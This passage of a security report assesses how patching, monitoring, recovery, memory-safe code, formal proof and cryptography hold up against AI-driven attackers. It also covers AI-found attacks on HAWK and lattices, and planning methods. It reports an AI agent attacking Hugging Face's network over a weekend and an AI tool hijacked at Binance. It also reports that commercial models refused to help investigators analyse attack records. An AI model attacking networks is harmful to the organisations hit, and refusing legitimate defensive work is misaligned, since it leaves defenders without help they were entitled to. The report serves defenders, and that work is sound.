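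Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the records were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards treated the investigators like attackers. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it advises others to have such a model ready in advance. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a research review, treats the refusals as a general problem with safeguards that cannot identify who is making a request. It also labels the facts of the case preliminary because they come from the organisations involved.

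It is less clear whether better alarms would have caught the agent sooner. The security vendor Elastic matches each stage of the attack to detection rules it already sells. That supports detection by behaviour, which does not need to recognise a new tool. But Elastic made the match after the attack, and a list of rules does not show how many false alarms they raise during normal operations. As a fairer test, Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded actions through a company's own monitoring and counting how many go by before an alarm sounds. The company should then run its legitimate jobs through the same rules to count false alarms.

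A model's developer can also watch for attacks. OpenAI says the safeguards around its public products would have detected this attack as unsafe, but such safeguards don't help against attacks that use an open-weight model.

### When 20 minutes becomes too slow

The fastest solve of AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no defenders, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Four halvings would cut that to 19.9 minutes, just under the 20 minutes that Organisation B needed for its slowest workstation. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours, or about one and a half halvings. Three more improvements of that size would bring the fastest time below 20 minutes. The 15.4-hour median would need six halvings to fall below 20 minutes.

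These figures give only a rough idea of how much room defenders have, because they measure different things. AISI timed a whole attack, whereas Organisation B's 20 minutes is the time it took to deal with one workstation. What defenders actually have is the time between the first alarm they can recognise and the damage:

time to respond = length of the attack × (1 − share completed before the first alarm)

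In a 318-minute attack, defenders have almost four hours to respond if the alarm comes a quarter of the way through, but 16 minutes if it comes when the attack is 95 per cent complete. A late alarm may therefore leave them too little time even against today's models. In a 20-minute attack, an alarm a quarter of the way through leaves 15 minutes. Organisation B met that 15-minute limit on two of its three workstations.

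An attacker in a defended network may also have to slow down to avoid setting off alarms, and some steps depend on events that a model cannot speed up, such as an administrator logging in. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But defenders should not count on attackers being slow. The agent at Hugging Face made thousands of failed attempts in a monitored network and still operated without interruption for a weekend.

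### Letting software disconnect machines

Software can disconnect a machine within seconds of an alarm, at any hour. But most alarms are false, and disconnecting the wrong machine can cost more than responding to the average alarm saves. Suppose a real intruder would cost the furniture maker £1 million if nobody responded. Automatic disconnection then saves money if the share of alarms that are real is higher than the cost of a mistaken disconnection divided by £1 million.

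| Machine | Cost of disconnecting it by mistake | Share of alarms that must be real | Worthwhile if 1 per cent are real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £100 | 0.01 per cent | Yes |
| File server | £2,000 | 0.2 per cent | Yes |
| Order system | £20,000 | 2 per cent | No |
| Saw controller | £50,000 | 5 per cent | No |

The 1 per cent comes from the untuned detector, which raises about 1,010 alarms a day. At that rate, even interruptions to laptops would cost the company about £100,000 a day, so it has to tune the detector before it automates anything. The answers also depend on the assumption that a real intruder would do £1 million of damage. If only one in ten would have done that much, the company should leave the file server connected too.

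An attacker can exploit automatic disconnection. If the furniture maker disconnected its order system at every alarm, anyone who could set off the alarm could cost the company £20,000 whenever they liked, without breaking into anything. A criminal group might demand money to stop. An intruder who hijacked the response software, as the Binance thieves did with one of the exchange's AI tools, could shut down many systems.

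A company can limit this risk by letting the software take only small, easily reversed steps. It could block a server's new outside connections while existing orders continue, or disconnect no more than ten machines an hour without a person's approval. With that cap, though, an intruder who takes over fifty machines in the first ten minutes would keep forty of them. For the most important systems, the company might allow an automatic shutdown only when two unrelated signals appear together, such as unusual behaviour and the use of a decoy password, because an outsider would find it harder to fake both.

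Someone still has to be on duty at all hours to handle what the software is not allowed to do alone. For a company with four hundred employees, that probably means paying an outside firm to watch its alerts at night and giving that firm the authority to disconnect systems. Organisation A's analysts saw alerts but had little authority to act on them, and faster software would not have changed that.

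### Rebuilding after the race is lost

Unlike the other controls, recovery can work even if nobody noticed the attack or understands how it happened. A clean copy of the order files is equally useful whether a person or an AI destroyed the originals.

In June 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya, destructive malware that Russian military hackers had spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Maersk's chairman said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Employees did much of the company's work by hand in the meantime, and volume fell by only about 20 per cent. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

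Maersk's recovery almost failed. The company had about 150 domain controllers, each serving as a backup for the others, and the malware wiped every one that was connected. Only one survived, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived.

NotPetya spread by itself, far too fast for staff to stop it, so the case is good evidence of what a company can do after completely failing to contain an attack. It is weaker evidence about an intelligent attacker, which would look for the backups before destroying anything else. A backup disk that stays plugged in offers little protection against an intruder with an administrator's powers. If staff connect it for an hour each night, an AI agent can wait for that hour. Some storage systems prevent anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a fixed number of days, which protects the backup during that time as long as the intruder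 cannot change the setting.

The intruder may also have been inside for longer than the backups go back. If the furniture maker keeps daily copies for 14 days and the intruder arrived 30 days ago, every copy may contain the intruder's program or altered files. If the company also kept monthly copies, the newest clean one would be between one and two months old. Small changes to figures are worse than encryption in this respect, because nobody knows when to start looking for a clean copy.

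Restoring from backup can bring back the intruder's access. At Organisation B, the testers copied the key the domain uses to sign login tickets, which lets anyone who has it forge a ticket for any user. A backup from the week before contains the same key, so administrators have to change it twice after restoring, because Windows also accepts the previous key. When Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, it also closed the route the agent had used and replaced many more credentials than it knew the agent had taken. A company can therefore start rebuilding without knowing how the attacker got in, but it should find out before it reconnects everything to the internet. Ten days of rebuilding is bearable once every five years, but doing it six times a year would take up 60 days.

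A rehearsal shows how long restoration takes. Copying 20 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about 44 hours, even if nothing goes wrong. Staff may also discover that the instructions are on a server they have just lost, or that the backup program requires a login from the domain they are trying to restore.

Manual operation keeps some money coming in during those hours. The furniture maker could print its cutting lists every evening, so that it still has them if an attacker encrypts its files. Employees could then run the saws from the machines' own control panels, provided that some of them still know how. But manual work is slow, and it is impossible on a machine that will not start without its server.

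Monitoring, response and recovery cannot make customer files secret again once an intruder has copied them. At Hugging Face, only 56 of the 17,600 actions sent data out, about 0.3 per cent, so a theft can be over after very little activity. A company can only reduce the harm beforehand, by storing less data, encrypting what it keeps, or limiting how fast data can leave.

### Verdict: recovery carries over, monitoring and response only if changed

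Monitoring will carry over only if it changes. Signatures will lose most of their value against attackers that can alter their tools for each target. Behaviour-based detection and decoys should last longer, if the company cuts false alarms to a number that people or AI can check the same day. The best evidence would come from trials in which the latest models attack a network with well-tuned monitoring and decoys. If the models usually reached their goal before raising an alarm that stood out from routine alerts, monitoring should be rated "loses value". If their skill at evasion continued to show as little improvement as it has so far, today's behaviour rules would need much less work.

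Incident response also carries over only if companies change how they do it. A team that works office hours is already too slow, since the agent at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours. A company needs software that can immediately disconnect ordinary machines and cancel stolen sessions, and someone on call with the authority to handle everything else. Response would lose its value if attackers regularly went from the first useful alarm to serious damage within a minute or two, or if they learned to provoke shutdowns that do more harm than the attacks.

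Recovery carries over against attacks that destroy or encrypt data, as long as the backups are out of the intruder's reach and staff have practised restoring them. It does not protect against theft, with or without better AI. Recovery would carry over less well if AI attackers often corrupted data for months before anyone noticed, or got back into restored systems faster than companies could block the way in.

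## Memory-safe code, formal proof and cryptography: how long the guarantees last

A company would need fewer patches, alarms and rebuilds if its software had fewer flaws. Memory-safe programming languages and mathematical proof can each rule out whole classes of flaws, and cryptography can keep a file secret even after an intruder has copied it. All three are hard barriers, which remove a route of attack for as long as their assumptions hold. A more capable attacker therefore has most to gain from finding a false assumption, and AI has begun to find them in cryptography.

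### What a memory-safe language rules out

In an older language such as C, the programmer has to make sure that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Suppose a program reserves room for a customer name of 20 characters and an attacker sends 200. If the code does not check the length, the last 180 overwrite the neighbouring data, which may include a record of where to find the next instruction. An attacker who overwrites that record can choose what the program does next. Mythos Preview exploited an overflow of this kind in FreeBSD. In a related error, a program keeps using memory after giving it up, as PHP did in one of the two PHP2Shell flaws.

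Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent ordinary code from making either mistake. They reject the program before it runs, or check each memory access and stop the program if an access is invalid. An attacker may still be able to crash the program by triggering the check, but that is much less serious than taking control of it.

Memory-safe languages do not prevent mistakes in what a program is supposed to do. WordPress is written in PHP, which is memory-safe for people who build websites with it. The flaw that four AI agents found in WordPress let an outsider insert commands into a database query and involved no memory error. The program that runs PHP code is itself written in C, however, so WordPress also depends on a layer that is not memory-safe.

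Rust also allows an exception. Programmers can mark a section of code as "unsafe" and manage its memory themselves, which they sometimes need to do to control hardware. Google's experience with its Android phone software suggests that this exception does little harm. Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. In about five million lines of Rust, Google found one potential memory vulnerability, in an unsafe section, and fixed it before release.

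Google achieved this mostly by changing how it wrote new code. It left most old code alone, partly because old code tends to have fewer flaws left after years of people finding and fixing them. That reasoning is weaker now that AI models find flaws in old code that people had missed for decades.

AI could also translate the old code. In 2024 DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a programme to automate translation from C to Rust. The hard part is preserving what the old program does, including behaviour nobody wrote down. The furniture maker's twenty-year-old ordering program may round lengths in an odd way, and the saws may be set to allow for it. If a translation rounds differently, the saws will cut boards to slightly the wrong length. The company could run both versions on five years of past orders and compare the results, but this would not test orders unlike any in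 those records.

### A proof that covers every input

Formal verification means stating a property that a program should have and proving mathematically that it has it for every input. For example, a program can find a name in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. It needs a function that calculates the middle position:

middle(low, high) = (low + high) / 2, rounded down

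The property is that if low and high are whole numbers and low is no greater than high, the result lies between them. The program then never reads outside the part of the list it is searching.

This is true because low + high is at least low + low and at most high + high, so half the sum lies between low and high. Rounding down cannot take it below low, because low is a whole number. This proof covers every possible pair. Testing all the pairs that fit in an ordinary 32-bit number would take about 73 years at a billion tests a second.

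For real programs, people or AI models write such arguments in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts each one only if every step follows from fixed rules.

### How a proved program can still fail

The developers may have proved the wrong property. A function that always returned `low` would also satisfy the property above, but it would make the program check names one by one, so searching a million names could take a million steps instead of about 20. An attacker might then overload the server by requesting many searches at once.

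A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the machine. The argument above treats numbers as unlimited in size, but a 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, the computer calculates their sum as −1,294,967,296, and the function returns a position outside the list. Java's standard search function contained this error for about nine years, until 2006. Calculating low + (high − low) / 2 avoids it, and the developers can then prove the property for 32-bit numbers. Some assumptions are harder to notice. A proof about the values a program calculates does not cover its timing, and Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, infers secrets from how long a processor takes to do something.

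Finally, a proved part may depend on an unproved one. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved most of it correct. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of errors in other compilers but only a few in CompCert, all in parts the proof did not cover. This is good evidence that proof works, and it also shows that a capable attacker would look in the unproved parts.

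Defenders benefit because they also know where to look for weaknesses. They can check each listed property and assumption, whereas nobody can list the unknown flaws in an ordinary program.

### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for all but a few developers. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years. CompCert, a compiler, needed less proof for its size, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proof still has eight times as many lines as the compiler.

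Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change the economics of formal proof because mistakes in a proof do little harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Users have to trust only the checker, a small program that can itself be proved correct.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports the largest test of this idea so far. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically turned the existing test programs, which pass these inputs to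 the libraries, into formal statements, so Claude could not choose an easier property to prove.

The result is narrower than "123 secure libraries". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits.

| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code | Whatever runs from 239 test entry points | Functions that no test calls |
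| Property | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether its answer is correct |
| Machine | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger than a test result. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random testing can try only a tiny fraction of them. While trying to prove that the libraries could not crash, Claude also found hundreds of errors that random testing had missed. One was an overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured documents.

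The proofs cover the compiled RISC-V instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But most PCs and phones use other processors, so their versions of the same libraries consist of different instructions and need their own proofs. Every new release needs new proofs too. Whether the guarantee lasts therefore depends on how easily AI can repeat the work.

The full set of proofs runs to about 180 million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes formal verification as previously too expensive for almost everyone. Reading these proofs at 10,000 lines a day would take a person 49 years, but a person only has to check the properties and assumptions. The cost has fallen, but comparing 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years doesn't show by how much, because the seL4 team proved that its kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger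 property than not crashing.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, an important piece of code that compresses data, follows its published specification. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and applied Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs, to it. New code like this can have both memory safety and formal proof from the start.

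Galois, a company that sells formal methods, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proof could end the race to patch each new flaw. This seems plausible for libraries that read files or compress data, because their specifications are short and rarely change. It is much less plausible for the furniture maker's web shop, because somebody would have to state precisely what every kind of user may do. The WordPress flaw shows how easily a large program can break even a rule as simple as "only administrators can run code". *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, recommends verifying widely used code of under 200,000 lines first and using other measures for the rest.

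### What cryptography assumes

Cryptography has mathematical proofs too, but most of them depend on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, or lets one check the other's digital signature. RSA, one of the oldest methods, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product seems to take far too long. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently.

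Cryptographers already knew that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections and signatures. No such machine exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved post-quantum replacements, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. AI is a different threat because a better method of attack found by a model may need only ordinary computers.

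### HAWK, a candidate that did not survive

HAWK was a candidate for another post-quantum signature standard. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch national research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

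The Hacker News (2026) reports that the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108. That would still take about 10 million years at a billion billion operations a second, but NIST's lowest security category requires about 2^143, so HAWK-512 no longer qualified.

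The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, but Anthropic had already told them about it in June, as the company newsletter qtonicquantum points out. No working system used HAWK, and the attack does not affect ML-DSA. In the same publication, Anthropic described a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. That attack does not affect full AES.

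Researchers had been able to look for attacks on HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Its case is good evidence that a few years of human review no longer justify confidence in a new scheme, but weaker evidence about older schemes, which far more people have tried to break.

### The lattice results of 30 November

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. One such problem is finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The grids these schemes use also have a repeating structure, which keeps keys short but gives an attacker a pattern they might exploit.

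On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on certain structured lattices, found by an unreleased Claude model. The attack requires a quantum computer, and its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the lattice gets larger. But slower growth doesn't guarantee a faster attack at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(20 × log₂ n), where the 20 is invented for illustration. At n = 256 the new attack takes 2^1280 steps, compared with 2^256 for the old one. At n = 4,096 the new attack is faster, taking 2^2880 steps instead of 2^4096.

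The real attack is also slower than its predecessors at today's sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Shao (2026) reports in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* that panel member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz compared the resources needed to "a computer much larger than the observable universe". Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

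CIRG nevertheless considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. The main question is whether they will make the standards themselves easier to break. The standards reach higher security levels by adding more structured components rather than enlarging each one, and the new attack gains its advantage only as each component grows. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers fewer patterns to exploit.

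NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer far too small for the new attack could still break RSA. However, CIRG mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI has therefore already overturned an assumption that many computer scientists relied on about how long certain problems must take to solve.

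### The December warning about cryptography in use

Two days after the lattice results, American agencies separately disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued the joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies did not consider the discoveries an "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA on its own urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

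Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has confirmed that a newly discovered threat to encryption is valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Nobody has published the discovery. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involves quantum computers, but he does not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

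Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In a comment quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Valsorda also suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies did not mention any great advance in quantum hardware. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several common methods, but accepts larger versions of established ones as a stopgap.

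Hurst read the same guidance with less confidence. The NSA had already specified the larger versions in earlier guidance, so they would appear on its list with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems. The public wording does not show which reading is right, but this matters little for planning because both support moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA sooner. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have jointly given the same advice.

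The official deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography have not changed. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to have moved by the end of 2030. An American executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures in the most important government systems, and 2035 for everything else.

### Why data recorded today can be read later

An attacker who cannot break an encrypted message today can store it until they can. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. A later patch cannot protect a stolen message, because the attacker's copy keeps its old encryption.

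Suppose the furniture maker fits out bank vaults and has to keep the drawings secret for 10 years. It needs 4 years to replace its encryption, and attackers learn to break the old method after 8. Drawings it sends today become readable 2 years too early. Drawings it sends just before the switch need to stay secret until year 14, so they become readable 6 years too early. If the company switches within 1 year, the worst case falls to 3 years, but it still can't protect the drawings it has already sent.

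Signatures differ from encryption because a forged signature works only while somebody still accepts the old method. Agencies have therefore usually given encryption priority. Valsorda thinks signatures have become urgent as well, which makes sense if an attack on them already exists. Signatures are also harder to replace in some equipment. The saws' controllers may accept any update with the manufacturer's signature, and if the method of checking that signature is fixed in a chip, the manufacturer has to replace it.

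### Using two algorithms and being able to replace them

A company can reduce its dependence on any one assumption by using two algorithms together. In a hybrid, two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the final key, so an attacker has to break both algorithms. If each algorithm independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both failed would be 1 per cent.

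The two failures may not be independent, since one AI model could find attacks on both. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a mathematical advance that broke both, the hybrid's chance of failing would be at least 5 per cent. The hybrid that web browsers commonly use combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, this hybrid already depends mainly on ML-KEM. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics, and wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography even if they are less efficient.

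When a system signs data with two algorithms, the receiving computer must check that both signatures are valid. If it accepts either one, an attacker only needs to forge the weaker signature, so adding the second algorithm makes the system less secure.

No algorithm is certain to last, so companies also need to be able to replace one quickly, which specialists call cryptographic agility. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes it part of the move to post-quantum methods.

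To replace an algorithm, a company first has to know where it uses that algorithm, including in backups, door locks and suppliers' equipment. Its programs should read the choice of algorithm from a setting that administrators can change, and they need room for larger data. A common ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a small device may not be able to handle the larger size. The company should rehearse the change as it would rehearse restoring a backup. It also has to switch off the old algorithm afterwards, because otherwise an attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to make both sides use it.

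Much of this work falls to suppliers. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update themselves will get it automatically. The furniture maker's website and laptops will probably be upgraded this way, but its saws and its old ordering program will not.

### Verdict: memory safety and proof carry over, cryptography only if changed

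Memory-safe languages and formal proof should keep most of their value against much more capable attackers, because neither depends on attackers lacking skill or patience. AI is also making both cheaper to use. Each prevents only certain kinds of flaw, so a company still needs its other controls. This assessment would be less favourable if attackers often broke into proved software because the proof's assumptions were wrong, for example because the processor had an undiscovered fault, or if they found a way to get false proofs past the checkers.

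Cryptographic protections carry over only if companies can replace the algorithms. Equipment that has to last ten years is a poor investment if its algorithm is built in permanently, however good that algorithm looks today. Companies should move their long-lived secrets to post-quantum hybrids first, choose the highest security level each system can support, and buy only equipment whose algorithms they can replace.

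Public-key cryptography would deserve a more favourable rating only if better models searched hard for attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA for several years without making either easier to break. CIRG has asked AI developers to publish their failed attacks, including how much effort they spent on each system. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether an algorithm has resisted attack or nobody has tried to break it. Public-key cryptography should be rated "loses value" if practical attacks break several unrelated kinds within a few years, faster than companies can replace them. Two offices could still exchange long AES keys by hand on a disk, but a web shop could not do that with every customer.

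## Choosing measures when the probabilities are unknown

Most controls carry over only if a company pays to change them, and few companies can afford to change everything at once. The furniture maker has to divide this year's budget between patching, access rules, backups and new equipment, without knowing how capable attackers will be when that equipment is five years old. The standard economic formula for security spending requires probabilities that nobody has, but military and environmental planners have developed methods that require fewer.

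### The Gordon-Loeb formula and its missing inputs

The best-known formula comes from a 2002 paper by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out its inputs, which the original model treats as constant. They are the probability p of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds, and the loss ℓ from a breach. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each further pound achieves less than the one before. The company should choose the z that minimises

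expected cost = S(z, v) × p × ℓ + z

For the two families of breach-probability functions S that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best security investment z is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss v × p × ℓ.

Suppose the furniture maker has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked this year, an attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and a breach costs £1 million. The expected loss is £200,000, so the company should spend at most about £74,000 more on security. If spending z cuts the chance of success to 0.4 / (1 + z/50,000), the first £50,000 halves that chance. The best amount to spend is then £50,000.

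If AI makes the same controls less effective, so that halving an attack's chance of success costs £200,000, the best amount to spend falls to zero, because even the first pound spent saves no more than a pound. If AI also raises the probability of an attack to 90 per cent, the best amount becomes about £68,000. The company would need to know both effects to use the formula, but it doesn't know either. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of whether language models can help with such decisions, notes that accurate estimates of attacker capability, control effectiveness and potential loss are often unavailable.

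Researchers have tried to make the model more realistic, but their changes can move the recommended spending in opposite directions. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, allow for several periods and sudden jumps in the chance of a breach, and find that a new technology could lower the best level of spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides rationally how much to invest. It finds that the original formula generally recommends spending too little, and that a defender may be justified in spending as much as the entire potential loss.

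*Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) reports experiments in which a few controls prevented most of the damage even when the inputs were uncertain. This supports starting with basic controls. However, the experiments varied the inputs of one risk model, which may not fit an attacker that invents its own routes.

### Writing down what each control assumes

A company can learn a good deal without probabilities by listing what its current plan assumes. RAND developed this method, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps: identify the important assumptions, find out which of them are vulnerable, define signposts, define shaping actions and define hedging actions.

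An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false. It is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it false. In a later book with the same title, Dewar calls assumptions that meet both tests "load-bearing, vulnerable".

The US Army, for example, had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That presence could have ended because Europe was overrun, because the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or because the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although that had once seemed unlikely. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners not to rule out improbable changes too early.

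To stop people from simply extending current trends, they also asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and to write ten yes-or-no questions whose answers would tell them what the Army should now look like. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter. The furniture maker's staff could try this with a three-year sleep, and might ask, "Can a free model take over a Windows domain overnight?" If the company would change its plan on learning that the answer was yes, its current plan assumes that the answer is no.

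Below is the result for some common controls.

| Control | What it assumes about the attacker | Type of assumption | Could AI break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every two weeks | Needs weeks to turn a patch into an attack | Speed | Yes |
| Answering alarms in office hours | Needs days to reach anything important | Speed | Yes |
| Being too small to attract attention | Must spend a skilled person's time on each victim | Cost | Yes |
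| Extra hops and slow logins | Gives up when progress is tedious | Cost | Yes, unless failed attempts raise an alarm |
| Signatures of known tools | Reuses tools that somebody has recorded | Skill | Yes |
| Yearly permission reviews | Cannot combine permissions that look harmless | Skill | Yes |
| Segmentation | Cannot take over the firewall or find a forgotten connection | Skill and knowledge | Partly |
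| Passkeys | Cannot forge a signature or talk the help desk into a reset | Skill | The second part more easily than the first |
| Old in-house software | Does not know how the program works | Knowledge | Yes |
| Built-in cryptography | Knows no mathematical shortcut that experts have missed | Knowledge | Yes |
| Disconnected backups | Cannot reach the copies, and did not alter the data earlier | Skill and patience | The second part more easily than the first |

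Assumptions about speed and cost look the weakest. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will improve faster than defenders can adapt, because attackers' work is easier to speed up. Generous and colleagues describe a similar problem in national defence, where planners relied on science advancing at about the same pace as the building of new systems. At the 1994–2016 rate of progress, programs that predict the shapes of proteins would not have reached the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved until the 2070s.

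For each weak assumption, the company can then look for two kinds of action. A shaping action tries to influence whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. Suppose the plan assumes that staff will notice an intruder before any serious damage. Installing decoys is a shaping action because it makes early detection more likely, while rehearsing a full restoration is a hedging action. The furniture maker can't affect how fast open-weight models improve, so it can only hedge against assumptions about their progress being wrong.

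To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. For example, the managers might imagine that it is March 2029 and criminals can take over any office network within an hour. They then list what they would wish they had done in 2026. Some of these measures, such as keeping printed cutting lists, will be cheap enough to take at once.

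Assumption-based planning was designed to strengthen an existing plan, so it gives less help with choosing between plans. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and the best evidence they offer is that Army planners found it useful.

### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making, which RAND developed around 2000, builds on assumption-based planning but also compares plans. It grew partly out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight.

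*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to choose a plan without a single best estimate of the future. Analysts use a computer model to test several candidate plans under many combinations of assumptions. They look for what each plan's failures have in common, revise the plan to address those failures, and test it again. The aim is a robust plan, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures.

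*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) summarises an early application to climate policy. The model had far too many possible combinations of inputs to run them all, so the analysts selected a representative 1,611. They found that subsidies for clean technology could usefully supplement a carbon tax if, among other conditions, the technology became cheaper as more people adopted it. People who disagreed about the future could at least see which of their disagreements affected the choice of policy.

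The furniture maker could do something similar with a spreadsheet. It might vary the time to exploit from minutes to weeks, the price of an attack from £1 to £100, and the number of forgotten servers from none to ten. Perhaps a plan based on fast patching would fail in almost every run where exploits appeared before patches, whatever the attack cost. The company would then know to watch the time to exploit more closely than the price of tokens.

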